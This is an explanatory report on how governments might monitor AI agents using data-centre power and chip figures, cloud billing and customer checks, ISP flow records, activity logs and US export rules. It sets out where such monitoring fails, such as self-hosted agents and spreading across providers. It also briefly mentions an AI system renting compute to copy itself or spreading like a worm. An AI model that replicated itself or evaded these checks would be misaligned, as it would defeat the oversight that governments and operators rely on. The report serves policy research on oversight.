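# How governments can monitor AI agents through data centres, cloud providers, internet service providers and incident reports

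## Who holds records of what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. While a chatbot just answers a question, an agent asked to find a cheap flight will search several websites, compare fares, change its plan when a seat sells out and, if its user allows it, pay. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Its opening example is Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, much as a person does. NIST, the US standards agency, now describes agents that work autonomously for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop.

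Software that acts by itself is much older than AI agents. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, give the examples of trading bots and advertisement-buying systems. Their designers fixed the possible actions in advance, so an outsider could mostly list what the program might do. An AI agent works out its steps as it runs, so an official can't learn much about what it did on a particular day by reading its code or knowing which product it is. The official needs records from when the agent ran, and private companies hold most of them.

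Thousands of copies of one agent product may run at once. Each running copy, with its own task and memory, is an agent instance, and the person or organisation it runs for is its operator. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs an AI model and sells access to it. A compute provider, such as a cloud company or data centre owner, owns or rents out the hardware on which models and agents run. Some firms fill several of these roles, but the agent's software, the model it calls and the website it acts on are usually on different machines with different owners, and each owner keeps records for its own purposes.

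### One flight booking and its records

In a hypothetical case, the office manager of a small firm in Leeds tells an agent to find the cheapest return flight from Manchester to Lisbon on given dates, and to book it if the fare is under £180. Her firm is the operator. The agent's software runs on a machine that the agent's maker rents from a cloud company, which leases space in another company's data centre.

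The software sends her instruction to a model running on the provider's hardware, which may well be in another country. The model returns a next step, such as a search on three particular sites. The software runs the search, sends the results back and receives another step. This loop might run forty times before anything is booked.

An internet service provider can keep a flow record of each connection it carries. The record lists the addresses and ports at both ends, the times and the volume of data, but not the content, which encryption normally hides. The firm's provider in Leeds carries only the short exchange between the manager and the agent service. It has no record of the forty calls to the model or the visits to the airline, because those pass between data centres. If the manager had run the agent's software on her office computer, the provider would have carried all of those connections.

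The airline's website logs page requests from an address that belongs to the cloud company, then a booking in a passenger's name. Two price-comparison sites log searches that did not lead to a booking. None of the three sites has a record of the £180 limit or of the agent's visits to the other two.

Card networks and AI companies have begun to build special arrangements for payments by agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The payment network then issues a substitute card number, and the charge goes to the user's real card. Mastercard's related system,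 Verifiable Intent, creates a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised the agent to do. Such a record would be valuable to an investigator because it shows what a person agreed to, not just what a program did.

A real booking can involve still more firms. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a live demonstration, announced on 12 November 2026, in which Booked AI supplied the agent, Travelport supplied the live fares and processed the booking, Basis Theory held the card details in a vault, Mastercard matched the payment against the traveller's approval, and the airline remained the seller. Anyone reconstructing that purchase would have these five companies to ask, in addition to the model provider, the cloud company and the networks.

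The table shows the invented case. Its retention periods are only examples, because companies set many such periods by policy or contract, and the law differs from country to country.

| Party | What it records | How long it might keep it | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre owner | Power use, cooling, tenants | Years, if it chooses; the readings take little space | Which programs run, and for whom |
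| Cloud provider | Customer account, payment, machines rented, hours, data volumes | Billing records for years, technical logs for less | Normally, the task and the content of the agent's work |
| Model provider | Account, prompts, outputs, amount of use | From hours to years, depending on the contract | Steps the software takes without reporting them to the model; sometimes the final customer |
| Internet service provider | Subscriber, flow records | Depends on national law and storage costs | Encrypted content; traffic on other networks |
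| Website | Requests, addresses, searches, bookings | Server logs for weeks or months, bookings for longer | The instruction; activity on other sites |
| Payment firm | Amount, seller, time, card, sometimes the user's approval | Years, for disputes and financial rules | How the agent arrived at the purchase |

The model provider's records are the most informative but also the least stable. Some business customers buy access on terms that forbid logging, though even these terms have exceptions. Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours in 2024 (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents*, 2024). A legal duty to keep logs does not guarantee useful ones either. The European Union's AI Act requires logs from some AI systems, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that the Act defines no format for a record of an agent's session. Two companies could therefore both comply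 and still keep logs that are hard to combine.

### Four questions a government may ask

A government request for "data on AI agents" is vague. The government may want to know how much agent activity there is, what a given agent did, who is behind it, or how many agents there are. Records that show one of these often don't show the others.

The volume of agent activity is the easiest thing to estimate because doing so doesn't require identifying anyone. Electricity use, rented machine-hours and the amount of text that a model provider processes all rise with agent activity. They also rise when people chat with a model or a laboratory trains a new one, so these totals are better for setting an upper limit on agent activity than for measuring it.

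Reconstructing what an agent did requires an activity log, a stored record of its inputs, outputs and actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the log capture each agent's actions, the messages between agents, the intermediate outputs and enough context for an investigator to rebuild the sequence that led to a failure. In the Lisbon case, the agent's maker and the model provider could each supply much of this, but the airline could supply only the last few minutes.

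Investigators find out who is behind an agent through accounts, contracts and identity checks, and even a perfect log of its actions may not help. Tang and Saadé explain that online services attribute actions to whoever logged in, but an agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions, across several services and for more than one principal. The investigator then has to establish which agent acted, on whose authority, through which tools and after how many delegations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes an identifier, which shows that an agent took part in an activity, from a registration, which ties that agent to a legal person who must answer for it.

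The number of agents is probably the hardest of the four questions to answer, because data is missing and because somebody has to decide what counts as one agent. If the Lisbon agent starts three helpers, one for each website, and closes them after a minute, the count could be one or four. A cloud company would see one rented machine, perhaps shared with hundreds of other customers' agents. To tell copies apart, records need an identifier for each instance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends such identifiers so that investigators can separate the actions of otherwise identical agents. Existing surveys cover products rather than instances. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products and reports that nobody has clear answers even on who develops the most influential ones and in which fields they operate.

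### The framework of identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of this approach comes from a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, which defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The paper argues for examining agents in use, as well as models in a test laboratory, because users change agents after testing. They connect new tools, adjust the model or write different instructions, so two instances of the same system can behave quite differently. The paper calls the company that runs an agent or its model the "deployer" and the person instructing it the "user". These terms correspond roughly to the model provider and the operator. The paper proposes three measures.

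An agent identifier is a mark that shows others an agent is acting. Its designers must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. It could be a line in the header of the request to the airline's website, indicating either that some agent sent the request or that this particular instance did. It could also link to what the paper calls an agent card, which might list the agent's tools and permissions, safety test results for the underlying model, and the people and firms responsible. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier in the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Part of such a system now exists in commerce. OpenAI asks online shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, which Pogorelec describes as a method for verifying signed requests from bots.

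Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's behaviour while it acts, mostly automatically, and flagging or blocking anything that breaks a rule. It does not require anyone to store the activity, just as a messaging filter can delete a message without keeping the conversation. It suits clear limits, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. It can also detect patterns across many agents. One agent moving money quickly may be harmless, but a great many doing so at once could overload a service or unsettle a market. Real-time monitoring misses harm that nobody can recognise at the moment of the action.

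Activity logs let investigators review an agent's actions later. They can hold anything from a brief summary to every input and output, but more detail brings higher costs and greater privacy risks. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that screens and hires staff over a long period, whose bias may become visible only when someone compares hiring across many companies. Logs for such cases would have to be kept long after the agent stops running, so a 72-hour retention period would be far too short.

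All three measures work best in a centralised deployment, where a company runs the agent and its inputs and outputs pass through that company's systems. In the most decentralised case, a person downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy and run, and operates the agent on their own or rented hardware, so no model provider has a log to hand over. The paper suggests that compute providers could notice very large deployments and ask the customer for proof of safeguards, and that websites or banks could refuse agents that carry no identifier. But a small deployment on private hardware does not stand out, and an agent that clicks through a website like a person need not declare itself. Outright bans may make such concealment more common, because they give anyone who still wants to use an agent a reason to hide it, as when United Airlines barred unauthorised third-party agents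 from booking flights (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, 2026).

Later writing has called for continuous monitoring more than for new types of record. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies can meet many of the AI Act's duties with periodic reports, which may leave regulators unable to follow agents that change after release. It argues that regulators need to monitor agents' behaviour continuously, and need the staff and equipment to do so.

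### Why governments want the records, and the case for restraint

Crime and harm are the most familiar reasons for wanting records of what agents do. Tang and Saadé describe fraud and phishing campaigns in which agents stay within normal patterns of behaviour, so the tests websites use to catch bots do not detect them. Prosecutors and victims then need another way to find the person responsible. Economic statistics are a less familiar reason. Chan and colleagues count lost jobs and changes in market structure among the effects of agents that may be visible only in aggregate. A labour survey counts people, so when an agent takes over a clerk's work, the survey shows one fewer clerk but not that an agent now does the work.

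Responders need different information in an emergency, as the agent incidents of 2026 showed. They have to know which machines to disconnect and which company to call. Tang and Saadé point out that responders can often isolate a system or revoke access before anyone has established who was behind the activity. But they may not know how far the problem extends. Stopping one agent may require stopping others that it started, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

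The same paper gives the main argument against collecting this information. If agents book people's travel, answer their letters and handle their money, information about the agents is nearly information about the people. It may even be easier to gather, because much of it passes through a few intermediaries. A handful of compute providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Power could also concentrate in certified companies if banks and websites accepted only those companies' agents. Users would then have to use them, even if their logging was intrusive or their products served some users poorly, such as speakers of a minority language.

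For these reasons, Chan and colleagues did not recommend adopting their measures immediately. They suggested starting with voluntary standards and limiting access to the least detail and the fewest records that a legitimate purpose requires. Their model for exceptions is the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying information only on traders above a set threshold. How far access can be limited depends on what a government wants to know. It can receive totals of activity as statistics without names, but to investigate one agent and its operator it needs identifiable records and some authority to demand them. Counting agent instances requires someone to hold records detailed enough to tell them apart, although the published number need not identify anybody.

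## Data centres: estimating how many agents the hardware could run

An agent needs a model to choose its next step, and running the model takes chips and electricity. A government that knows how much AI hardware its country holds can estimate how many agents that hardware could run at once, without asking any company for a log. The estimate gives a loose upper limit on the number of agents actually running on that hardware.

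### What outsiders can observe

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. A site that draws as much electricity as a city needs a grid connection, planning permission, backup generators and a lot of cooling equipment, most of which appear in public documents or satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can roughly estimate a building's power use from the cooling units around it.

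The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits. Its database, described in *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record for a single site's IT power, the power available to its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

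Computing power at the largest sites has grown faster than electrical power. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's output. The highest figure for a single site rose from 80,000 at a Google site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million in July. Newer chips do more work per watt, so officials who track only electrical power will underestimate the growth.

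Chip sales provide a second way to estimate computing capacity, including at sites that nobody has photographed. Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures, then uses customs and production data to work out where the chips went (*AI chips*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

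Customs records can be misleading, though. Chinese data for the fifteen months to June 2025 show $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia, but Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion exported to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the gap is consistent with chip smuggling but doesn't prove it. A government that relied on Malaysia's export figures would have wrongly placed most of those servers in Malaysia.

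In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI cautions that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The November estimate covers what all the chips sold so far can do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The researchers combined chip sales with an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model serves agents. A conversion from chips to agents can therefore be badly out of date within a year.

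### What owners must report

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database, which the Commission set up in 2024. The first reports were due that September, and later ones are due each May. The reports cover floor area, installed power, energy and water use, reused heat, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Totals by country are public, but figures for individual sites are confidential.

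This database is useful for estimating power, but it does not distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, let alone agents from other work. A bank and a model provider may file very similar reports about their data centres.

US federal energy surveys were not designed to track individual data centres. The Energy Information Administration's annual survey of electricity companies divides sales among homes, commerce, industry and transport, and usually includes a data centre's consumption in the commercial total. An official who wants figures for individual sites has to use data from utilities, state permits or estimates like Epoch's.

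*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes that governments track chip shipments, gather AI chips into a small number of registered data centres and send inspectors to check the inventories. These measures are meant to make a halt to dangerous AI development enforceable, but the resulting register would also provide the power and chip figures needed to estimate the number of agents.

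### A ceiling on agents running at once

A simple formula turns power into a number of agents:

N = P × s × e / r

P is the power that the AI chips draw, in watts, and s is the share of it that goes to serving agents. The chips produce e tokens (words or parts of words) per joule of energy, and one working agent uses r tokens per second. A watt is one joule per second, so P × s × e gives the tokens per second available to all agents, and dividing by r gives the number of agents.

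The best source for e and r is a test that measures them together. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fix bugs in public software. The benchmark adds agents until the system can no longer serve each one at a set speed. The result, in agents per megawatt, is e divided by r, multiplied by a million.

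NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300 system and 2,600 for the older H200. Both ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with three-quarters of responses at 30 tokens per second or faster. If each agent generates 30 tokens per second (r), the GB300's energy efficiency (e) is 61,400 × 30 / 1,000,000, or 1.84 tokens per joule.

Suppose that the chips in a data centre draw 100 megawatts and half of that serves agents. The ceiling is then:

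N = 100,000,000 × 0.5 × 1.84 / 30 ≈ 3.1 million agents

The same site filled with H200 chips could run only 130,000 agents. Software may explain some of that gap, since NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

A separate estimate gives a similar answer for the newer chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a rack of 72 GB200 chips running another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, and checked the results against real tests. The modelled rack produced about 400,000 tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request. If such a rack draws about 120 kilowatts, e is 3.3, and one megawatt serves about 95,000 sessions at Epoch's assumed 35 tokens per second per user. With 25,000 input tokens per request, output falls by about 70%, so one megawatt serves about 29,000 sessions.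 NVIDIA's figure lies between these two.

An official with only a power reading would know much less about e and r. In the table, the site is still 100 megawatts and half its power still serves agents, but e and r vary tenfold.

| Tokens per joule (e) | r = 10 tokens per second | r = 30 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 million | 1 million | 300,000 |
| 1.84 | 9.2 million | 3.1 million | 920,000 |
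| 6 | 30 million | 10 million | 3 million |

The estimates range from 300,000 to 30 million agents, a hundredfold difference, even though the site's power is known exactly. Tenfold uncertainty is reasonable. In Epoch's model, lengthening the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the combined output of the world's newest Nvidia chips fortyfold, from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million. NVIDIA describes the benchmark as using speeds of 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second, so r alone can vary tenfold.

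The two errors also tend to shift the estimate in the same direction. A system that serves each agent faster usually produces fewer tokens in total, so a high r often comes with a low e. It is therefore safer to take both figures from one test than to take efficiency from one source and speed from another.

The power figure can also cause errors, because Artificial Analysis counts only the power that the chips and their memory draw, not the power used by other processors, networking and cooling. Multiplying its result by the capacity of a site's grid connection therefore overestimates the number of agents. If half the electricity goes to other equipment, the site can run at most half as many agents as that calculation gives.

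The estimate also depends on which tokens are counted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now reports total tokens processed as its main result, including stored input that the system reuses. In the *AA-AgentPerf* data, a request averages about 27,000 input tokens, while the median output is about 150. Dividing the total by an agent's output speed would therefore inflate the estimated number of agents many times over.

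Outsiders know least about s. Epoch AI argues that the leading AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power. It says the likely users of the rest include smaller language-model companies, image and sound generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. However, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agent-like work now dominates commercial inference. A value of 0.5 may suit a site that mainly serves a popular coding agent, but it would be far too high for one that mainly trains models.

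Epoch's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) also estimates a global ceiling. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, between 2025 and 2027. It calculates how many GB300-class chips this memory could supply and multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run. The result is about 30 to 170 million agents at once for the most capable models, and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware per agent. The total hardware is the same in both cases, so a government that doesn't know which models its data centres run can't narrow this range much.

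Li and Bye define an agent as one session that runs continuously, and all these figures count only active agents. An assistant that runs twice a day to sort its owner's email uses almost no computing power in between. Hardware that can run only a few thousand agents at once could therefore support millions of such assistants, provided that their active periods were spread out.

Actual use may move closer to the maximum the hardware could support if chips become scarce. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them about 3.4-fold, though it called its demand figures highly uncertain. The maximum is a poor guide to how many agents are running when chips are idle, but if customers are queuing for capacity, most chips are busy and the main uncertainty is what they are being used for.

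### What work, for whom and in which country

The ceiling is the number of agents the hardware could run if its owners devoted a given share of it to them, not the number it is running. An empty building can have a large grid connection and run no agents.

Knowing who owns a data centre doesn't tell us who its agents work for either. Epoch's list of sites shows that SpaceX owns Colossus 1 but Anthropic uses it, and that SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. For a large site at Nusajaya in Malaysia, the list doesn't include a user. Even when a user is listed, that company may serve millions of customers of its own. Satellite images can't identify those customers, but cloud companies can identify some of them through customer checks.

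The main difficulty with a national estimate is that an agent's model can run in a different country from its user or the websites it acts on. In the Lisbon booking, the manager was in Leeds while the model may have run abroad. Because 72% of recent AI computing power is in the United States, many countries probably have far more agents acting for their residents than their own data centres could run. A country's data centres therefore limit how many agents can have their models run there, but not how many act on its websites or for its residents. Conversely, when a small country hosts a large data centre whose users are almost all foreign, that data centre could run far more agents than act for the country's residents.

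### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use power in different patterns. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate one step together, exchange results and start the next, so their power use rises and falls in unison, while the average stays high for days or weeks. When a site runs inference for the public, its power use follows demand, rising in the day and falling at night. An inspector with a fast enough meter might be able to tell one very large training run from a busy public service, but annual energy reports don't show these patterns.

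Barnett and colleagues list "workload classification based on external measurements" as one way to monitor data centres, but they report no test of its accuracy. Classification would probably work best on a site that does only one kind of work and whose owner does not try to hide it. Operators can use batteries to smooth the swings in a training run's power use, or keep chips busy with useless calculations. One common form of training also looks like inference because it largely is inference. The model attempts many tasks, and its developers use the results to improve it. Quilici and colleagues note that operators can run batch jobs and very long-running agents for maximum output when nobody is waiting for a quick reply. Such work could keep the chips busy all night, much as training does.

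Agents and chatbots are even harder to tell apart, because the same chips may run the same model for both, but their requests differ. Quilici and colleagues describe agent sessions that last tens or hundreds of turns, carry a long and growing history, and start short-lived helpers in bursts. In their tests of DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. The server's software could easily record this pattern.

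An electricity meter outside a data centre could not show how many agents were running inside, because data centres process many users' requests together. A model first reads its input, which mainly takes calculation, and then writes its output one token at a time, which mainly takes fast memory. A single session might leave a recognisable trace in the power use as it moved from one stage to the other. But Epoch explains that operators commonly overlap the stages, so that one user's input uses capacity that another user's output leaves idle. In Epoch's simplified model, a rack is most productive at around 870 simultaneous users with short requests, and the meter would record only their combined load. A person who pastes in a long report and asks for a summary can also produce much the same load as an agent that reads a long file.

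Some agents run outside data centres. A good home computer can run a small open-weight model, and its electricity use doesn't stand out from that of other household appliances. Barnett and colleagues list monitoring or restricting consumer hardware as a possible measure, but hope that governments could exempt it unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread. Small commercial sites can also go unnoticed. Based on NVIDIA's figure for the GB300, a server room just below the EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold could run up to about 30,000 agents at once.

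## Cloud providers: customer identity, billing and workload records

A cloud company has to know who pays for its machines, so a government can use the company's billing records to find out who rented the hardware that an agent ran on, and how much of it they rented. An electricity meter outside a data centre can't identify these customers. The billing records contain little about what the agent did.

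### What the company knows about its customer

A new customer typically gives a cloud company a name, an email address, a telephone number and a payment card. The company logs each sign-in and the internet address it came from, each machine the customer starts or stops, the storage in use, and the volume of data going in and out. It charges for most of these, so it has good reason to measure them accurately. It also tracks how heavily the machines are used, to find faults and plan capacity.

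Cloud companies don't normally inspect the files, programs or prompts on a rented machine. Confidentiality terms prevent them from examining exactly what a customer is doing, which leaves them with broad measures such as chip-hours, according to Egan and Heim (2023) in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. One exception is child sexual abuse material, which the law already requires compute providers to detect and report, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

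In the Lisbon booking, the cloud company's customer is the agent's maker. The account shows the maker's name and a machine that ran for some hours, which may have served hundreds of users at once. It doesn't show the office manager in Leeds, so an official who started with the cloud company would have to go to the maker next. If the office manager had rented a server herself and installed the agent's software on it (a self-hosted agent), the account would identify her firm directly.

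### Customer checks designed for training runs

Banks must identify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and report it. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require similar know-your-customer checks from compute providers. They wanted to find the developers of the most capable models, and their proposal did not cover the computing power used to run models after development.

Under their scheme, the government sets a threshold in total computing operations. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. The provider converts the chip-hours on a customer's bill into operations and compares the total with the threshold, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80%.

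Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider checks these details against government registers. The customer outlines what it will use the computing power for and says whether it will sublet any. The provider cuts off any customer that reaches the threshold without having passed these checks.

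Afterwards the provider watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer who had planned only to run a model. It reports customers who match a government list of risk factors. The list might include an unclear source of funds, an entry on a US trade blacklist, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

The threshold suits large training runs because almost no customer comes near it by accident. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less or far more. A run of that size needs thousands of connected chips and costs tens of millions of dollars, so the customer usually has to negotiate with a sales team in advance.

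Agents use computing power in much smaller amounts. GPT-4's training is commonly estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose an agent's model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, with about two operations per parameter, and writes 30 tokens per second. Over a year, one agent running continuously would use:

2 × 50 billion × 30 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

At that rate, about 210,000 agents would have to run all year to reach the threshold. Reading long inputs could increase the work tenfold, which would reduce the number to about 21,000. A large commercial service might cross the threshold, but a criminal group with 500 agents would remain far below it.

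Egan and Heim mention agents once, in a footnote. An AI system might try to rent more computing power for itself, for instance to make copies, and an identity check could establish whether a real legal entity was behind the account. But copies of an agent's software could run on machines too small to reach a threshold designed for training, so renting them would never trigger the check.

### Four roles for compute providers

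Heim and colleagues see a problem in governments' heavy reliance on AI companies' own reports. They argue that compute providers could act as intermediaries, as airlines do when they verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding. A provider would serve as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider helps protect models and data from theft. This role applies to agents too, but it gives a government no information about them.

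As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores basic information about who used how much computing power. Heim and colleagues list attribution after an incident among the benefits of this role, and it is the provider role that transfers best to agents. If a bank traces an attack to an internet address, the cloud company can look up which account had that address at the time. This works for a machine of any size, provided the company has kept the record.

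Verifying what customers report is harder. Heim and colleagues conclude that billing and hardware data are probably enough to tell whether a large job is training or inference, and how much computing power it used. Checking more detailed facts, such as which data a developer trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. Telling whether a model is serving agents or chatbots would probably require this access too. A provider that looked only at chip use could confirm that a customer was running a model, but not that it was running 300 agents.

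The last role, enforcer, lets a provider restrict or cut off a customer. Heim and colleagues' examples include an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider can switch off a small server as easily as a large cluster, but copies of the agent may be running elsewhere. If the machine belongs to an agent company, switching it off would also stop the agents of innocent customers.

Heim and colleagues do not count services that sell access to a ready-made model as compute providers, but they say the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. Many agents reach their models through such services.

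### An agent on a £5 server

Suppose a fraudster rents a small virtual server, with an ordinary processor and no AI chip, for £5 a month. He installs agent software that sends each step to a model provider over the internet, and runs 20 agents that write to pensioners. The small server is enough because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model's replies. The heavy computing happens on the model provider's chips. If the model provider rents those chips, the computing appears on its cloud bill, not the fraudster's.

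His own cloud company has a record of a customer who pays £5 and whose server exchanges modest amounts of encrypted data with a model provider and various websites. The record for a small shop with a customer-service chatbot might look much the same. A threshold based on AI chips would not catch him, whether it was set at 1,000 chips or ten.

The table compares his server with two larger uses of the cloud.

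| | Large training run | Agents with their own model on rented AI chips | Agent software on a small server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | AI developer, usually with a negotiated contract | Agent company or other business | Anyone with a payment card |
| Machines | Thousands of connected AI chips | From one chip to thousands | One ordinary processor, often shared |
| Pattern of use | Steady for weeks | Follows demand | Low, with short bursts |
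| What the provider can infer | Probably that it is training | Inference, but not how many agents | Possibly that the server calls a model |
| Reaches a training threshold | Yes, at the leading developers | Only for very large services | No |

Identity checks could still help with the £5 server if they applied to every account. Egan and Heim suggest two tiers, with light checks for all cloud customers and detailed checks for customers near the threshold. The light tier would matter more for agents.

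### US rules since 2021

The United States came close to adopting the light tier for foreign customers. In 2021, to combat hacking, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of account applicants. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to implement both orders. It would have required cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify foreign customers and record their names, addresses, means of payment and the internet addresses they used. These checks would have applied however little computing power a customer rented, so they would have covered a foreign fraudster renting a £5 server. The separate duty to report AI training was much narrower, with an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations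 set by Executive Order 14110.

The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order remained, so the department could still have required the identity checks, but it does not appear to have done so.

US policy then concentrated on who could use advanced chips. In 2009, the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had taken the position that its rules didn't cover renting computing power. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in another country.

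In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider some chip sales to China case by case, with conditions on remote use. The recipient must vet its own customers, including those who rent the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Applicants must also describe those checks to BIS and list intended remote users in countries such as China, Belarus and Cuba, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The government therefore receives the names of some cloud customers, but only those who will use a particular shipment of chips.

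A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

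Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed rather than running time. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and work as a whole, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading chips across connected buildings.

An Nvidia H200 has a rating of about 15,800 TPP, so about 760 H200s would reach the threshold. Renting that many for a year would cost about $20 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour. The 760 H200s would draw about 0.53 megawatts and could run about 1,400 coding agents at once, based on Nvidia's figure of 2,600 agents per megawatt. About 200 of the newer GB300 chips would reach the same threshold, according to Nvidia's specifications, but they could run about 17,000 agents.

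An agent deployment could therefore meet the threshold, but only if it served a company from one of the listed countries and ran its model on rented chips. A British or American firm could run a million agents without falling under this part of the rule. The words "direct or indirect access" might also cover a service that sells Chinese companies the use of a model. Even then, the rule would apply because of the customer's nationality and the chips used, and the licence would not show how many agents were running.

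The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments there to companies based in the United States are exempt if whoever exports or transfers the chips files reports, according to Morrison Foerster. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. They could help officials estimate how much hardware is in those five countries, but they don't cover cloud customers in general.

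### Resellers, false names and foreign providers

Resale can hide the final customer even when everybody gives a real name. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. A check that stopped at the first buyer would have found only Megaspeed. Resale is also normal in the agent business, where a company may rent machines from a cloud provider and offer agents to thousands of users. Officials would need each firm in the chain to keep records of its own customers.

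Fraudsters can also hide their identity by using stolen cards, breaking into other people's accounts, or setting up companies that conceal the real owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to declare their owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud company's sign-in and payment records may still show that one person controls several accounts.

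When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller ones to avoid being reported, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to split training runs across cloud providers to stay below a threshold in the same way. They suggest that providers compare customer lists through private set intersection, which reveals only the names that two lists share. Competition law may limit such sharing, although US regulators have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats.

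Splitting a training run across providers makes it less efficient, because its chips have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. Agents can often work separately, so their operator loses little by spreading them over several providers. Each provider would then have a record of a small, unremarkable customer.

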